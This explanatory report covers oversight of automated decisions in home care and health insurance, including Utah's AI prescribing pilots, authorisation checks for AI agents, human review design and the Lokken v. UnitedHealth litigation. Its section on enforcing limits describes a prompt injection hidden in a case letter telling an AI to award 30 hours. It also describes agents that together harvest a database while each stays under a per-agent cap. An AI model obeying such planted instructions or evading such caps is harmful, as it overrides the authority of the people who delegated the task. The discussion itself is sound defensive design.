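The last safeguard is weaker than it looks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. If a doctor does not perform the service after a refusal, there is nothing to appeal, and only an audit could show that the refusal was wrong. The firm also notes that earlier Medicare audits, which paid contractors contingency fees, led to denials and a large backlog of appeals. Requiring that a human make any refusal does not help much if that person has an incentive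 to refuse too often.

### Who faces scrutiny

Software that can approve cases but not refuse them still has considerable influence over who loses out, because it selects which cases go to someone who can refuse them. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 home-care recipients, with the same needs in both. The software confirms most people's hours automatically, but passes 100 cases from one neighbourhood and 300 from the other to caseworkers. If caseworkers wrongly cut hours in 5% of the cases they see, 5 people in the first neighbourhood and 15 in the second lose care they need. The software's routing caused this threefold difference, even though a person signed every cut.

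Defenders of the arrangement can reply that both neighbourhoods are better off with it than without it. If caseworkers had reviewed all 2,000 cases with the same error rate, they would have made 100 wrongful cuts instead of 20. This is a good reply as long as the error rate stays the same, but caseworkers may suspect that something is wrong with a case because it was sent to them. If this made them err in one case out of six, the second neighbourhood would suffer 50 wrongful cuts, as many as under full human review. The reply also depends on people whose cases go to a caseworker not waiting longer for care.

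Even then, the second neighbourhood can fairly complain that it bears most of the remaining errors. California's Act partly addresses this complaint by requiring insurers to apply their software equitably and prohibiting indirect discrimination in its use, which includes routing.

An organisation can also make the routing less informative. The agency could add a random share of the other cases to the same queue without marking them, so that a caseworker cannot infer anything from a file's arrival. The random cases would also show how often the software confirms hours that a caseworker would have changed. This takes staff time, and it puts some people through a review that nothing in their own case prompted.

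WISeR may soon route requests based on the provider as well as the case. CMS plans a "gold card" that would exempt providers from most reviews if Medicare has consistently approved their requests. That would spare them a lot of paperwork and focus reviews where CMS expects more waste. But two patients with identical needs could face different scrutiny because of their doctors' past requests, which neither patient can see or dispute.

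The objection is right that routing is an exercise of authority, but sending every case to a person would be a poor remedy, given the extra errors in the example. It makes more sense to rate routing like any other action, as the agency does when it lets the software move a case forward but not back.

### Widening authority in stages

Refusal is sometimes safer than approval. When software prescribes medicine, a wrong approval can injure the patient, whereas a refusal usually sends them to a doctor. The software should therefore be able to stop a case on its own but need permission to proceed.

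In a test in Utah, an app from the company Nolla Health has been able to start patients on acne medication without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. The app scores the acne from photographs of the face and selects one of eight creams or gels. Under what Utah calls "hard stops", it must block or refer anyone who is under 18 or pregnant, has severe acne, or has a condition that rules out the drug.

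Physician oversight loosens as the number of patients grows, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). For the first 100 patients, physicians review every prescription before it goes out. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that two physicians review each one. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

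To advance, the software must reach the required number of patients, agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases, and miss no hard stops. The state must also approve the move. The agreement and hard-stop conditions each cover a weakness in the other. If four of the first 100 patients should not receive the drug and the software prescribes for all 100, it still agrees with the physicians 96% of the time.

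A perfect record on hard stops can also mislead when there are few of them. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, software that misses a quarter of such patients would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

#### What the state learned from refills

Utah had already changed its method once. In January 2026 it agreed to let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. At first, Doctronic could apply for the second phase, in which renewals go straight to a pharmacist, after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medications. Utah's refill pilots cover as many as about 200 drugs each, so a total of 250 prescriptions could average little more than one per drug. Under the old rule, Doctronic could have qualified mostly on renewals of common drugs and then been allowed to renew others its software had hardly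 handled.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the AI, separately for acceptances and denials. Early results show why full review in the first phase is useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, physicians disagreed with six or seven renewals that would have gone straight to a pharmacist in the second phase.

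The sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's own. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal. The state refused to suspend the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chooses will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, remains opposed. He argues that AI practising medicine on its own must meet the same high standards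 as humans, and doubts that it can.

The system's authority can also be reduced quickly. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review by physicians.

The home-care agency could use most of this approach for increases in hours, but not for cuts. Evidence from a first stage can show that errors are rarer than people feared, but it doesn't make each error less harmful. A week with the wrong acne cream will probably cause redness or dry skin, so a weekly review afterwards is tolerable. A week without enough home care could cause more serious harm, and a review afterwards would find the mistake only once Ms R. had lost the hours.

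### Deciding which data the system may use

The software can act at the right level and still use the wrong data, so the agency needs a second list. It should show where each piece of data comes from, what the software may use it for, and which legal ground permits that use. For an agency in an EU country, the list might begin like this.

| Data | Source | Permitted purpose | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
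| Mobility need | Assessor's visit | Setting hours | Public task, and the provision of social care |
| Hospital stays | Hospital records | Setting hours | Public task, and the provision of social care |
| Dementia diagnosis | Family doctor | Setting hours, choosing a trained carer | Public task, and the provision of social care |
| Relative in the home | Applicant's form | Setting hours | Public task |
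| Address | Applicant's form | Letters, planning visits | Public task |

The health data need a second legal ground because the GDPR gives them extra protection. Listing the data often reveals some that nobody can justify using. In California, an insurer reviewing a request may ask providers only for information it reasonably needs for the review.

#### Labels and purposes

The agency can attach a label to each value that records its source, permitted purposes, sensitivity, and the date someone last confirmed it. The label moves with the value, whereas a list in an office document has no effect once the data move to another program. The label on the entry about Ms R.'s relative would show that the entry was old, and the software could display the date next to the proposed cut.

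Values that the software calculates should inherit the strictest label among their inputs, because anyone who knows the formula can learn something about the inputs from the result. For example, a weekly award of 4 hours reveals all four inputs, since only someone with no mobility need, no hospital stays, no dementia diagnosis and a relative at home can receive it.

If results always inherit the strictest label of the data they derive from, the agency's accountants cannot use its total spending for the month, because that total is calculated from health data. Somebody therefore needs the authority to approve a looser label for totals like this, and the audit trail should record each approval.

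Most access rules depend on who is asking, but purpose-based rules also depend on why. The program that plans carers' routes receives Ms R.'s address but not her mobility score. Her caseworker can open her file to set her hours but may not search it for a colleague who investigates fraud, because that is a separate purpose and needs its own legal basis. People can give a false reason, but the agency can make this harder by accepting "setting hours" only if the person asking has an open assessment for that applicant.

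Purpose limits also apply to outside suppliers. California's Act prohibits using patient data beyond the stated purpose. The agreement with Doctronic bars the company from selling user data or using it for advertising, even after removing names.

### Proxies and inferred facts

An organisation might delete a sensitive field in the hope of avoiding trouble. In a formula that people wrote, the field then has no effect. If the home-care agency deleted the dementia field, everyone with a diagnosis would lose three hours.

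It works much less well with a model that learns from past cases, because other fields can act as proxies, meaning that they carry much of the same information. Suppose the agency trains a linear model on its old awards, which gave one hour for each hospital stay and three for dementia, but removes the dementia field first. Suppose also that among applicants who are otherwise alike, each additional hospital stay goes with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of dementia. The model will then learn to give

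1 + 3 × 0.10 = 1.3 hours per hospital stay.

The extra 0.3 hours reflects the influence of dementia, which now affects the award through another field. Ms R., who has had two hospital stays and has no dementia diagnosis, would gain 0.6 hours. Someone with dementia who had never been in hospital would lose much of the three hours they used to get. The agency's awards would be less accurate and still not independent of the diagnosis.

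A postcode or first language can act as a proxy for ethnic origin even when ethnic origin is excluded from the model's inputs. This can happen unintentionally, and someone who checks only the list of inputs won't notice it. To detect it, the agency needs to compare results across ethnic groups, so it has to keep data on ethnic origin where the model can't use it, and only for this comparison. Measuring how much a field contributes to the recommendations is a separate task.

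Software can also infer sensitive facts, such as a stay in hospital from a gap in appointments. In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held (case C-184/20) that publishing the name of someone's partner can amount to processing data about that person's sexual orientation, because readers can deduce it. An agency should therefore list the facts it infers along with those it collects, and give them the same labels.

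Some systems infer what a person needs from what similar people usually need. In California, an insurer's software may not base a determination solely on group data. It must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances, as applicable. For example, an insurer cannot refuse a 20th day of rehabilitation merely because most patients go home after 19.

### Enforcing the limits outside the model

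A developer can write the table of levels into the instructions for an AI model, but the model may fail to follow them. The limits are much more reliable if a separate program checks each action before it takes effect. This check matters most for software agents, which use a language model to plan a task and then call other programs to carry it out.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how organisations control such agents. They argue that the check belongs at the moment when an agent tries to use a tool, whether to read a file, send a message or change a record. A broad permission at the start of the task is not enough, because nobody knows at that point what the agent will attempt. For the home-care agency, the check could ask:

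1. Which person gave the agent this task, and may that person do this?
2. Does the task cover this applicant and this action?
3. Do the labels on the data permit this purpose?
4. Does the table allow the action at this level?
5. Is the permission still valid?

The program refuses unless every answer is yes. It also refuses if no rule covers the action, so a gap in the rules causes a delay rather than an unauthorised cut. Delay can also do harm, particularly in urgent cases, so a refusal should pass the case to a person. Utah requires its prescribing tools to do this, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing on fewer cases.

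Suppose Ms R.'s caseworker asks an agent to prepare her assessment. The caseworker permits it to read the four inputs and draft a proposal, for this one file, until the end of the day. The caseworker may also approve cuts but cannot delegate that power to the agent because, under the table, only people may hold it. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, it can pass on only permissions it has, and preferably fewer. This makes every action traceable to a named person.

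Suppose a letter in the file contains a hidden instruction telling any AI that reads it to award 30 hours. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The agent may follow the instruction and try to change the award, but the attempt fails because the agent has no permission to write to that record. This check works even if the hidden instruction goes undetected. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a problem of permissions because the agent acts on an outsider's text with the user's authority.

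These principles have wide support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task needs) and traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. In practice, however, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person had delegated, and contest it later.

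They also found no good general solution for actions that are acceptable one at a time but harmful together. An agent with permission to read any single file could read all 12,000 in a night. The agency can cap the number of files per caseworker per day, but several agents working for different caseworkers could each stay under the cap and together still collect most of the database.

A permissions check also does not test whether the data are true. The proposal to give Ms R. 14 hours would pass every test on the list, because the right program read the right fields for a permitted purpose and only made a proposal. The caseworker would then have to notice the false entry about Ms R.'s relative.

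## Designing human review of high-impact recommendations

Choices the agency makes before Ms R.'s file arrives, such as how many minutes each case gets and whether the screen shows the age of an entry, largely determine whether a caseworker notices the false entry in it. Human review is meaningful when a trained person has the authority, time and evidence to reach a different result, and does not default to the system's output. The agency needs this kind of review for every proposed cut, because its table of levels leaves all decisions about cuts to people.

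### What the law asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between its developer and its deployer. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and interrupt it. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

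Effective human review requires both a compliant system and a deployer that lets reviewers use it properly. A developer can supply an override button, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must finish each week and what happens to reviewers who override recommendations often.

Colorado's law is more specific about the review itself. It requires a designated reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. The developer may still keep its source code and model weights secret.

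The Act does not define primary evidence, but the term makes little sense if it includes the database field that the software just read. A reviewer who checks the 14 hours against that field is comparing the software's input with itself. In Ms R.'s case, the assessor's report from the visit and a conversation with her are better candidates for primary evidence.

Colorado guarantees this review only on request, after an adverse outcome, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Staney, the rules adopted in November require a deployer to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". A company therefore cannot meet the requirement by having a second model check the first.

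The drafts of those rules also covered who may review. Mondaq reports that the October draft allowed an outside reviewer if the contract kept the deployer from influencing individual results, and that it protected reviewers from steering and retaliation. According to Duane Morris (2026), the August draft excluded the original decision-maker and that person's subordinates whenever feasible. Deployers should check the adopted wording on both points, though the reasons for them apply anywhere, since few people are keen to find their own mistakes or their manager's.

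A company can decline a review that is not commercially reasonable, but it must support the refusal with specific evidence. National Law Review lists the potential harm, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff among the relevant factors. The October draft also presumed that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. That presumption might not apply to a private care company that cut Ms R. from 18 hours a week to 14, since she would still receive most of her care. The company would still struggle to justify a refusal, because half an hour of staff time is little compared with the 208 hours of care she would lose each year.

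People in Colorado can also have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. A customer in Ms R.'s position could use this right to remove the relative from her file. If she thought her mobility need was 5 instead of 4, she would probably have to ask for a review.

### Before the decision or on appeal

Neither law sets out in much detail how to organise the work, but the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, does. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, not as a test of legal compliance. It lists what effective oversight could include, but does not cover what each feature costs or which to choose when money is short.

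The timing of the review matters most. The great advantage of an appeal is that the person affected takes part, and they often know something that isn't in the file. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) even let deployers ignore new information from people with incomplete files until those people asked for a review. Appeals also cost little to run, because most people never make one. But people who don't appeal get no protection, and in home care they may be those too ill to write a letter.

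Harm also continues while an appeal is pending. If a review took all 45 days that Colorado allows, Ms R. would lose about 26 hours of care before anyone restored her award. Suspending the cut during the review would prevent this loss. The August draft required such a suspension where possible. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes a similar pause in the October draft, which applies while a company corrects someone's data.

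Review before the decision protects people whether or not they complain. It costs more, and it usually leaves out the applicant, who knows the facts, because a caseworker reads the file alone. The agency can fix that by having the caseworker telephone the applicant before approving a cut. It should still let people who disagree with the result appeal to a different reviewer.

### Every case or a selection

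Reviewing only the largest cuts would save money but could miss faults that cause smaller ones. If the agency reviewed only cuts of more than five hours a week, nobody would look at Ms R.'s case. An outdated entry about a relative reduces an applicant's award by exactly four hours, so this rule would miss the fault unless something else had also reduced the award.

Random samples are better at revealing faults that nobody expected. The EDPS suggests auditing a set share of logged decisions, for example 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. But if 100 files contain the same error, a 10% sample will catch about ten of them, and the other 90 people depend on someone looking for their files. Sampling is therefore tolerable when the software has confirmed or raised someone's hours, but too weak when it has cut them.

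Software can also pass difficult cases to a person. In its earlier briefing, the EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts staff when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will do this unless someone has built it in. The home-care software could flag any entry that nobody has confirmed for a year, which would catch Ms R.'s. This check would miss a recent entry that was wrong from the start, so flags should never replace the review of cuts.

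### The staffing sum

In Crenshaw's comments on the Colorado draft, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no figures on what compliance would cost businesses. A rough figure for the cost of human review is easy to work out.

The home-care software recommends a reduction in 30% of its 12,000 assessments:

12,000 × 0.30 = 3,600 cuts a year

A proper review takes 25 minutes. The caseworker needs about ten to read the assessor's report and check the health entries, eight to call the applicant, and seven to decide on a figure and write down the reasons.

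3,600 × 25 minutes = 1,500 hours with one reviewer, or 3,000 hours with two

One full-time employee can provide about 1,200 hours of review a year, so the agency needs 1.25 full-time staff for single review and 2.5 for double review. Under the agency's table, a person must also decide first awards, which would add to these staffing needs.

A full-time employee works more than 1,200 hours a year, but cannot spend all of them on reviews. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It also recommends rotating staff between tasks so that reviewing does not become a habit. Spending 1,200 hours on reviews over 220 working days allows about 13 reviews a day, which would be a sensible quota.

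If the agency hires fewer people and still expects them to clear every case, the shortage comes out of the time for each one.

| Full-time reviewers | Hours a year | Minutes per case, one reviewer | Minutes for each of two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 1.25 | 1,500 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 10 | 5 |

When caseworkers shorten a review, they are likely to drop the telephone call first, because they still have to open the file and record a result. In Ms R.'s case, the call is the step that would reveal the mistake, and the agency's statistics would not show that it had been skipped.

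If one of the 2.5 reviewers falls ill and the other 1.5 take on the full caseload, each review shrinks from 25 minutes to 15. The agency can avoid this by letting the queue grow and keeping everyone in it on their current hours of care. The delay then costs the agency money instead of reducing applicants' care, which gives managers a good reason to find a replacement.

The 3,000 hours for double review equal the care that about 14 people in Ms R.'s position would lose in a year. An hour of a caseworker's time may cost more than an hour of care, but the review is still worth the money if wrongful cuts are even moderately common among the 3,600.

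### One reviewer or two

For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the case independently. If each reviewer overlooks 20 of every 100 visible mistakes, two who work separately will both miss only four.

The calculation is valid only if the two caseworkers review the recommendation separately. A second caseworker who can see a colleague's approval may defer to it as well as to the software. Each should therefore record a result before seeing the other's.

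Even then, two people who read the same false entry will make the same mistake. A second reviewer helps with lapses of attention and differences in judgement, such as how to read an assessor's notes on mobility. An agency with only 1,500 hours for review would do better with one caseworker who has 25 minutes and makes the call than with two who have 12.5 minutes each and don't. It could then add a second reviewer for the largest cuts. If these were a fifth of the total, the agency would need another 300 hours, or a quarter of a post.

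### What the reviewer sees, and when

A caseworker who sees "14 hours" first may read the file for reasons to accept it. The agency can hide the software's figure until the caseworker has recorded their own. This takes somewhat longer, but the recorded figure is also evidence that the caseworker made an independent judgement, and the agency can count how often caseworkers changed their minds after seeing the software's answer. As with routing, adding unmarked random cases to the queue helps keep the software's answer hidden. The EDPS also suggests periodically testing how well staff decide without the system, since they may lose the skill.

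The EDPS list also includes a confidence score, a statistical measure of how certain a model's output is. The score can direct reviewers to doubtful cases if it is accurate, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations marked 90% turn out to be right. But it is calculated on the assumption that the inputs are correct. A model trained on the agency's old awards could give a 98% confidence score to a recommendation of 14 hours for someone with Ms R.'s file, and the recommendation would fit the file even if the file were wrong. The present formula has no uncertainty to measure, and displaying "100%" would only discourage questions. The source and date on each entry's label would be more useful here.

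The screen should also hide sensitive data that the reviewer does not need. A caseworker setting Ms R.'s hours has no use for her ethnic origin or bank details, and can usually manage without the relative's name. The caseworker does need the number of hospital stays, but probably not the reason for each one.

Masking can hide information that a reviewer needs. Suppose the letter from Ms R.'s last hospital stay mentions that she was going home to an empty flat. Reducing the letter to "hospital stays: 2" on the screen protects her privacy but hides the most useful detail in the file. The agency could keep such documents closed by default and let a reviewer open one after stating a reason, which the audit trail records. A reviewer who never has access to the underlying documents would also have trouble meeting Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence.

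### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems let a reviewer approve a recommendation with one click but require a written explanation to override it. Approving is therefore quicker, which gives reviewers who are short of time a reason to approve. DLA Piper warns that this imbalance can quietly turn a tool for supporting decisions into one that makes them.

The agency should therefore require the same effort for both answers. One way is to ask the reviewer how they confirmed each input that affects the result. To approve Ms R.'s cut, the reviewer would have to say how they confirmed the information about the relative, and "it says so in the file" would not be enough. At two minutes a case, this takes 120 of the 1,500 hours.

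Reviewers can get around the requirement to give reasons by pasting the same sentence into every case. According to Duane Morris, Colorado's August draft addressed this by requiring reasons specific to the evidence and ruling out a restatement of the tool's general logic. Under that rule, "The formula deducts four hours for a live-in relative" would not be enough, but "Ms R. confirmed by telephone on 3 March that her relative lives with her" would be, and someone could check it later.

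Managers can undermine human review by setting the wrong targets. The EDPS includes suitable intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, meaning that reviewers try to protect the people affected. If an agency ranks caseworkers by the number of cuts they approve, they will try to approve more cuts instead.

### Breaking a tie

Suppose one caseworker arrives at 14 hours and the other at 18. Averaging the two figures would give Ms R. 16 hours, which is wrong whether or not the relative lives with her. The caseworkers should first identify the input they disagree on and get evidence about it. If they still disagree, a third person decides, and Ms R. keeps her current hours until then.

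The EDPS asks for this kind of documented tie-break, with escalation to senior management where necessary. Neither the senior person nor the owner of a level in the agency's table should be a manager whose budget benefits from the result.

The EDPS would also escalate cases in which a reviewer disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. That is reasonable if escalation gives the reviewer a second opinion. But if a caseworker needs a manager's consent to depart from a high-confidence recommendation, the caseworker no longer has the authority to override it, and in Colorado the review would no longer fit the legal definition.

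### Ms R.'s review

The table shows what would happen to Ms R. under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer finds | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer sees only the recommendation | Nothing odd | 14 |
| Two reviewers check the sum against the database | Correct arithmetic | 14 |
| The reviewer calculates the hours from the database before seeing the recommendation | The same total | 14 |
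| The screen shows when someone last confirmed each entry | An old entry | 18, if the reviewer asks about it |
| The reviewer must telephone before approving a cut | The relative has moved out | 18 |
| Ms R. appeals after the cut | The relative has moved out | 18, after weeks on 14 |

Contacting a source outside the database exposes the error. Hiding the recommendation and adding a second reviewer are both good practice, but neither helps her.

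With the full 25 minutes, the review might go as follows. The caseworker opens the file without seeing the recommendation and reads the assessor's report, which supports a mobility need of 4. The hospital records confirm two stays, and there is no dementia diagnosis. The entry about the relative comes from an old application form. The caseworker calls Ms R., asks who lives with her, and learns that she has lived alone since last year.

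Applicants have an incentive to say they live alone, so the agency should set a standard for the evidence it accepts, such as a signed statement, and apply it to everyone. Once Ms R. has met that standard, the caseworker records 18 hours. The screen shows the software's recommendation of 14 hours only after that entry, and the caseworker then enters an override with the date of the call.

The second caseworker does not need to telephone her again, because they can read the note of the call as evidence without seeing the first caseworker's figure, which is an opinion. The second caseworker also arrives at 18.

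### Stopping the system

If, in the same week, the caseworker finds three more relatives who have moved out, correcting those files won't stop the software from sending colleagues cuts based on the same outdated field. For this situation the EDPS recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets the people who supervise a system pause or halt all of it when they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal. Under the agency's table, any supervisor can already withdraw authority from the software. The EDPS would also give this power to the reviewers, who see the pattern first.

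The agency needs a safe fallback in case the software is halted. If the software stops proposing cuts, people who already receive care keep their hours. If it stops altogether, new applicants could be left waiting with no care, so caseworkers would have to work out first awards by hand. That is possible with this formula, but an agency that relied on a complex model would need to prepare a substitute in advance.

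Caseworkers who halt the software need protection from reprisal because the effects of a false alarm are easier to see than the benefits of a justified one. The agency makes about 69 cuts a week. If they average four hours each, a week's halt over a false alarm means providing about 280 hours of care that the agency did not owe. A justified halt prevents wrongful cuts, but no budget report will show them. The agency should write the power to halt the software into caseworkers' job descriptions, keep halts out of their appraisals, and let the director restart the software only with a written explanation of what was wrong.

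The EDPS warns that a system's design is deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and that no one should put it into use until the risks have been dealt with. Frequent intervention is a concern because reviewers also miss errors. If they catch four out of five wrongful cuts, 180 get past them in a year when they correct 720, compared with about 18 in a year when they correct 72.

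The EDPS sets no threshold for "frequent", so the agency should set one before it starts. If most overrides concern relatives who have moved out, the software could ask applicants to confirm old entries, as it is already allowed to do, before it calculates anything. Hiring more caseworkers would be the wrong response. After changing the software, the agency should also revise its reviewers' instructions and training, because the common mistakes may no longer be the ones reviewers learned to look for.

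In Colorado, overrides help a company rebut the presumption that its software materially influenced decisions, but a large number of them is also a sign that the software is unfit for its purpose.

A very low number of overrides is also hard to interpret. DLA Piper notes that it may mean the system performs excellently or that people rely on it too much. If the home-care caseworkers changed only five of 3,600 cuts in a year, the agency could not tell which was true without knowing how many of the cuts were wrong.

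## Measuring whether human review catches errors

When a caseworker misses an error, the approval looks like any other in the agency's statistics. To count missed errors, someone has to know the right answers before the review starts. Several experimenters have recently arranged this with people who review advice from AI.

### Experiments on reviewers

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

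These reviewers rejected the advice in 45% of cases, but they did not single out the biased advice, and the discrimination remained. Someone who saw only the rejection rate might well have concluded that oversight was working.

Switching to the fair version of the AI had more effect, reducing gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with the AI as without it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

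Participants in another study followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. With neutral advice or none, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases in the worst condition.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the second group scored about 62% on the other three. The doctors therefore resisted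 many of the errors, but their training did not fully protect them. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

Practice may not teach reviewers to catch errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had the algorithm explained to them and used it repeatedly.

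These experiments measure how well people judge advice from material on a screen. Many organisations carry out their reviews this way, but none of the experiments reproduces a caseworker's phone call to an applicant.

### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about a system's accuracy by pointing to the person who checks it, and so adopt software that it could not otherwise defend. If the software causes harm, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of the officials who chose it or the company that sold it.

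Green argues that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. Green does not propose removing the reviewers and letting the software decide.

Some reviewers do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families, so they did not depend on the score.

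In a review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where people alone outperformed the AI, however, the combination tended to do better than either. According to In-Mind's research summary *Human oversight of AI*, joint decisions can be slightly better than those people make alone, even in tasks where the AI alone does better still.

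These replies weaken Green's claim about what people can do, but not the claim about legitimacy. A reviewer with independent knowledge can help, but an agency can still point to the reviewer to excuse a bad system. Green's demand for evidence fits both sets of results, because it would allow the Pennsylvania arrangement and rule out one like that in the hiring experiments. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) likewise argues that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

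### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Outsiders cannot run an experiment inside an insurance company, so in the two best-known American disputes about review by insurers, they have had to rely on leaked documents, former employees' accounts and court filings.

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the medical news site STAT, explain that its nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

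The central allegation in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) is that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to decide when coverage should end. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022, aged 91. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-home care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. The complaint alleges that he was still too weak to leave and that his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. UnitedHealth admits the coverage dates and that it did not pay afterwards, but says it does not know what the family paid.

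#### The 1% target

The plaintiffs allege, based on reporting by STAT, that staff had to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's projection or face discipline and dismissal. According to Ross and Herman, internal documents set a target of 3% for 2022 and less than 1% for 2023, calculated across all of a case manager's patients. Under a 1% limit, ten patients projected to stay a total of 100 days could stay a total of 101. If one of them needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early.

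NaviHealth told the reporters that the target was one of several measures and was not applied to any individual patient's care. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said she was fired for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines.

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and about 122 doctors, called medical directors, make every denial without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help set when they review whether a patient still needs care.

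STAT's sources agree that a doctor makes the final decision, but they disagree about what happens before the file reaches the doctor. The company acknowledges that the tool helps set the review date. The tool therefore helps determine when a patient risks losing coverage, even if it never recommends a denial.

An earlier case also casts doubt on the claim that doctors never relied on the tool. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the tool projected a stay of 16.6 days for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Records obtained by STAT show that a naviHealth medical director cited this figure two days before her insurer, a different company, issued the denial. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The ruling concerned one patient and does not establish how UnitedHealth treated others.

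#### What the appeal figures can prove

The plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief", that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. Elsewhere in the complaint they restate this as a "90% error rate" for the tool. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they cite a study of 2021 marketplace plans under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about reversals and the 1% target, and adds that the 90% figure appears to come from data on the whole market.

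Suppose that both figures were right and the company issued 10,000 denials:

- 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 appeals
- 20 × 0.90 = 18 reversals
- 10,000 − 20 = 9,980 denials that nobody examined again

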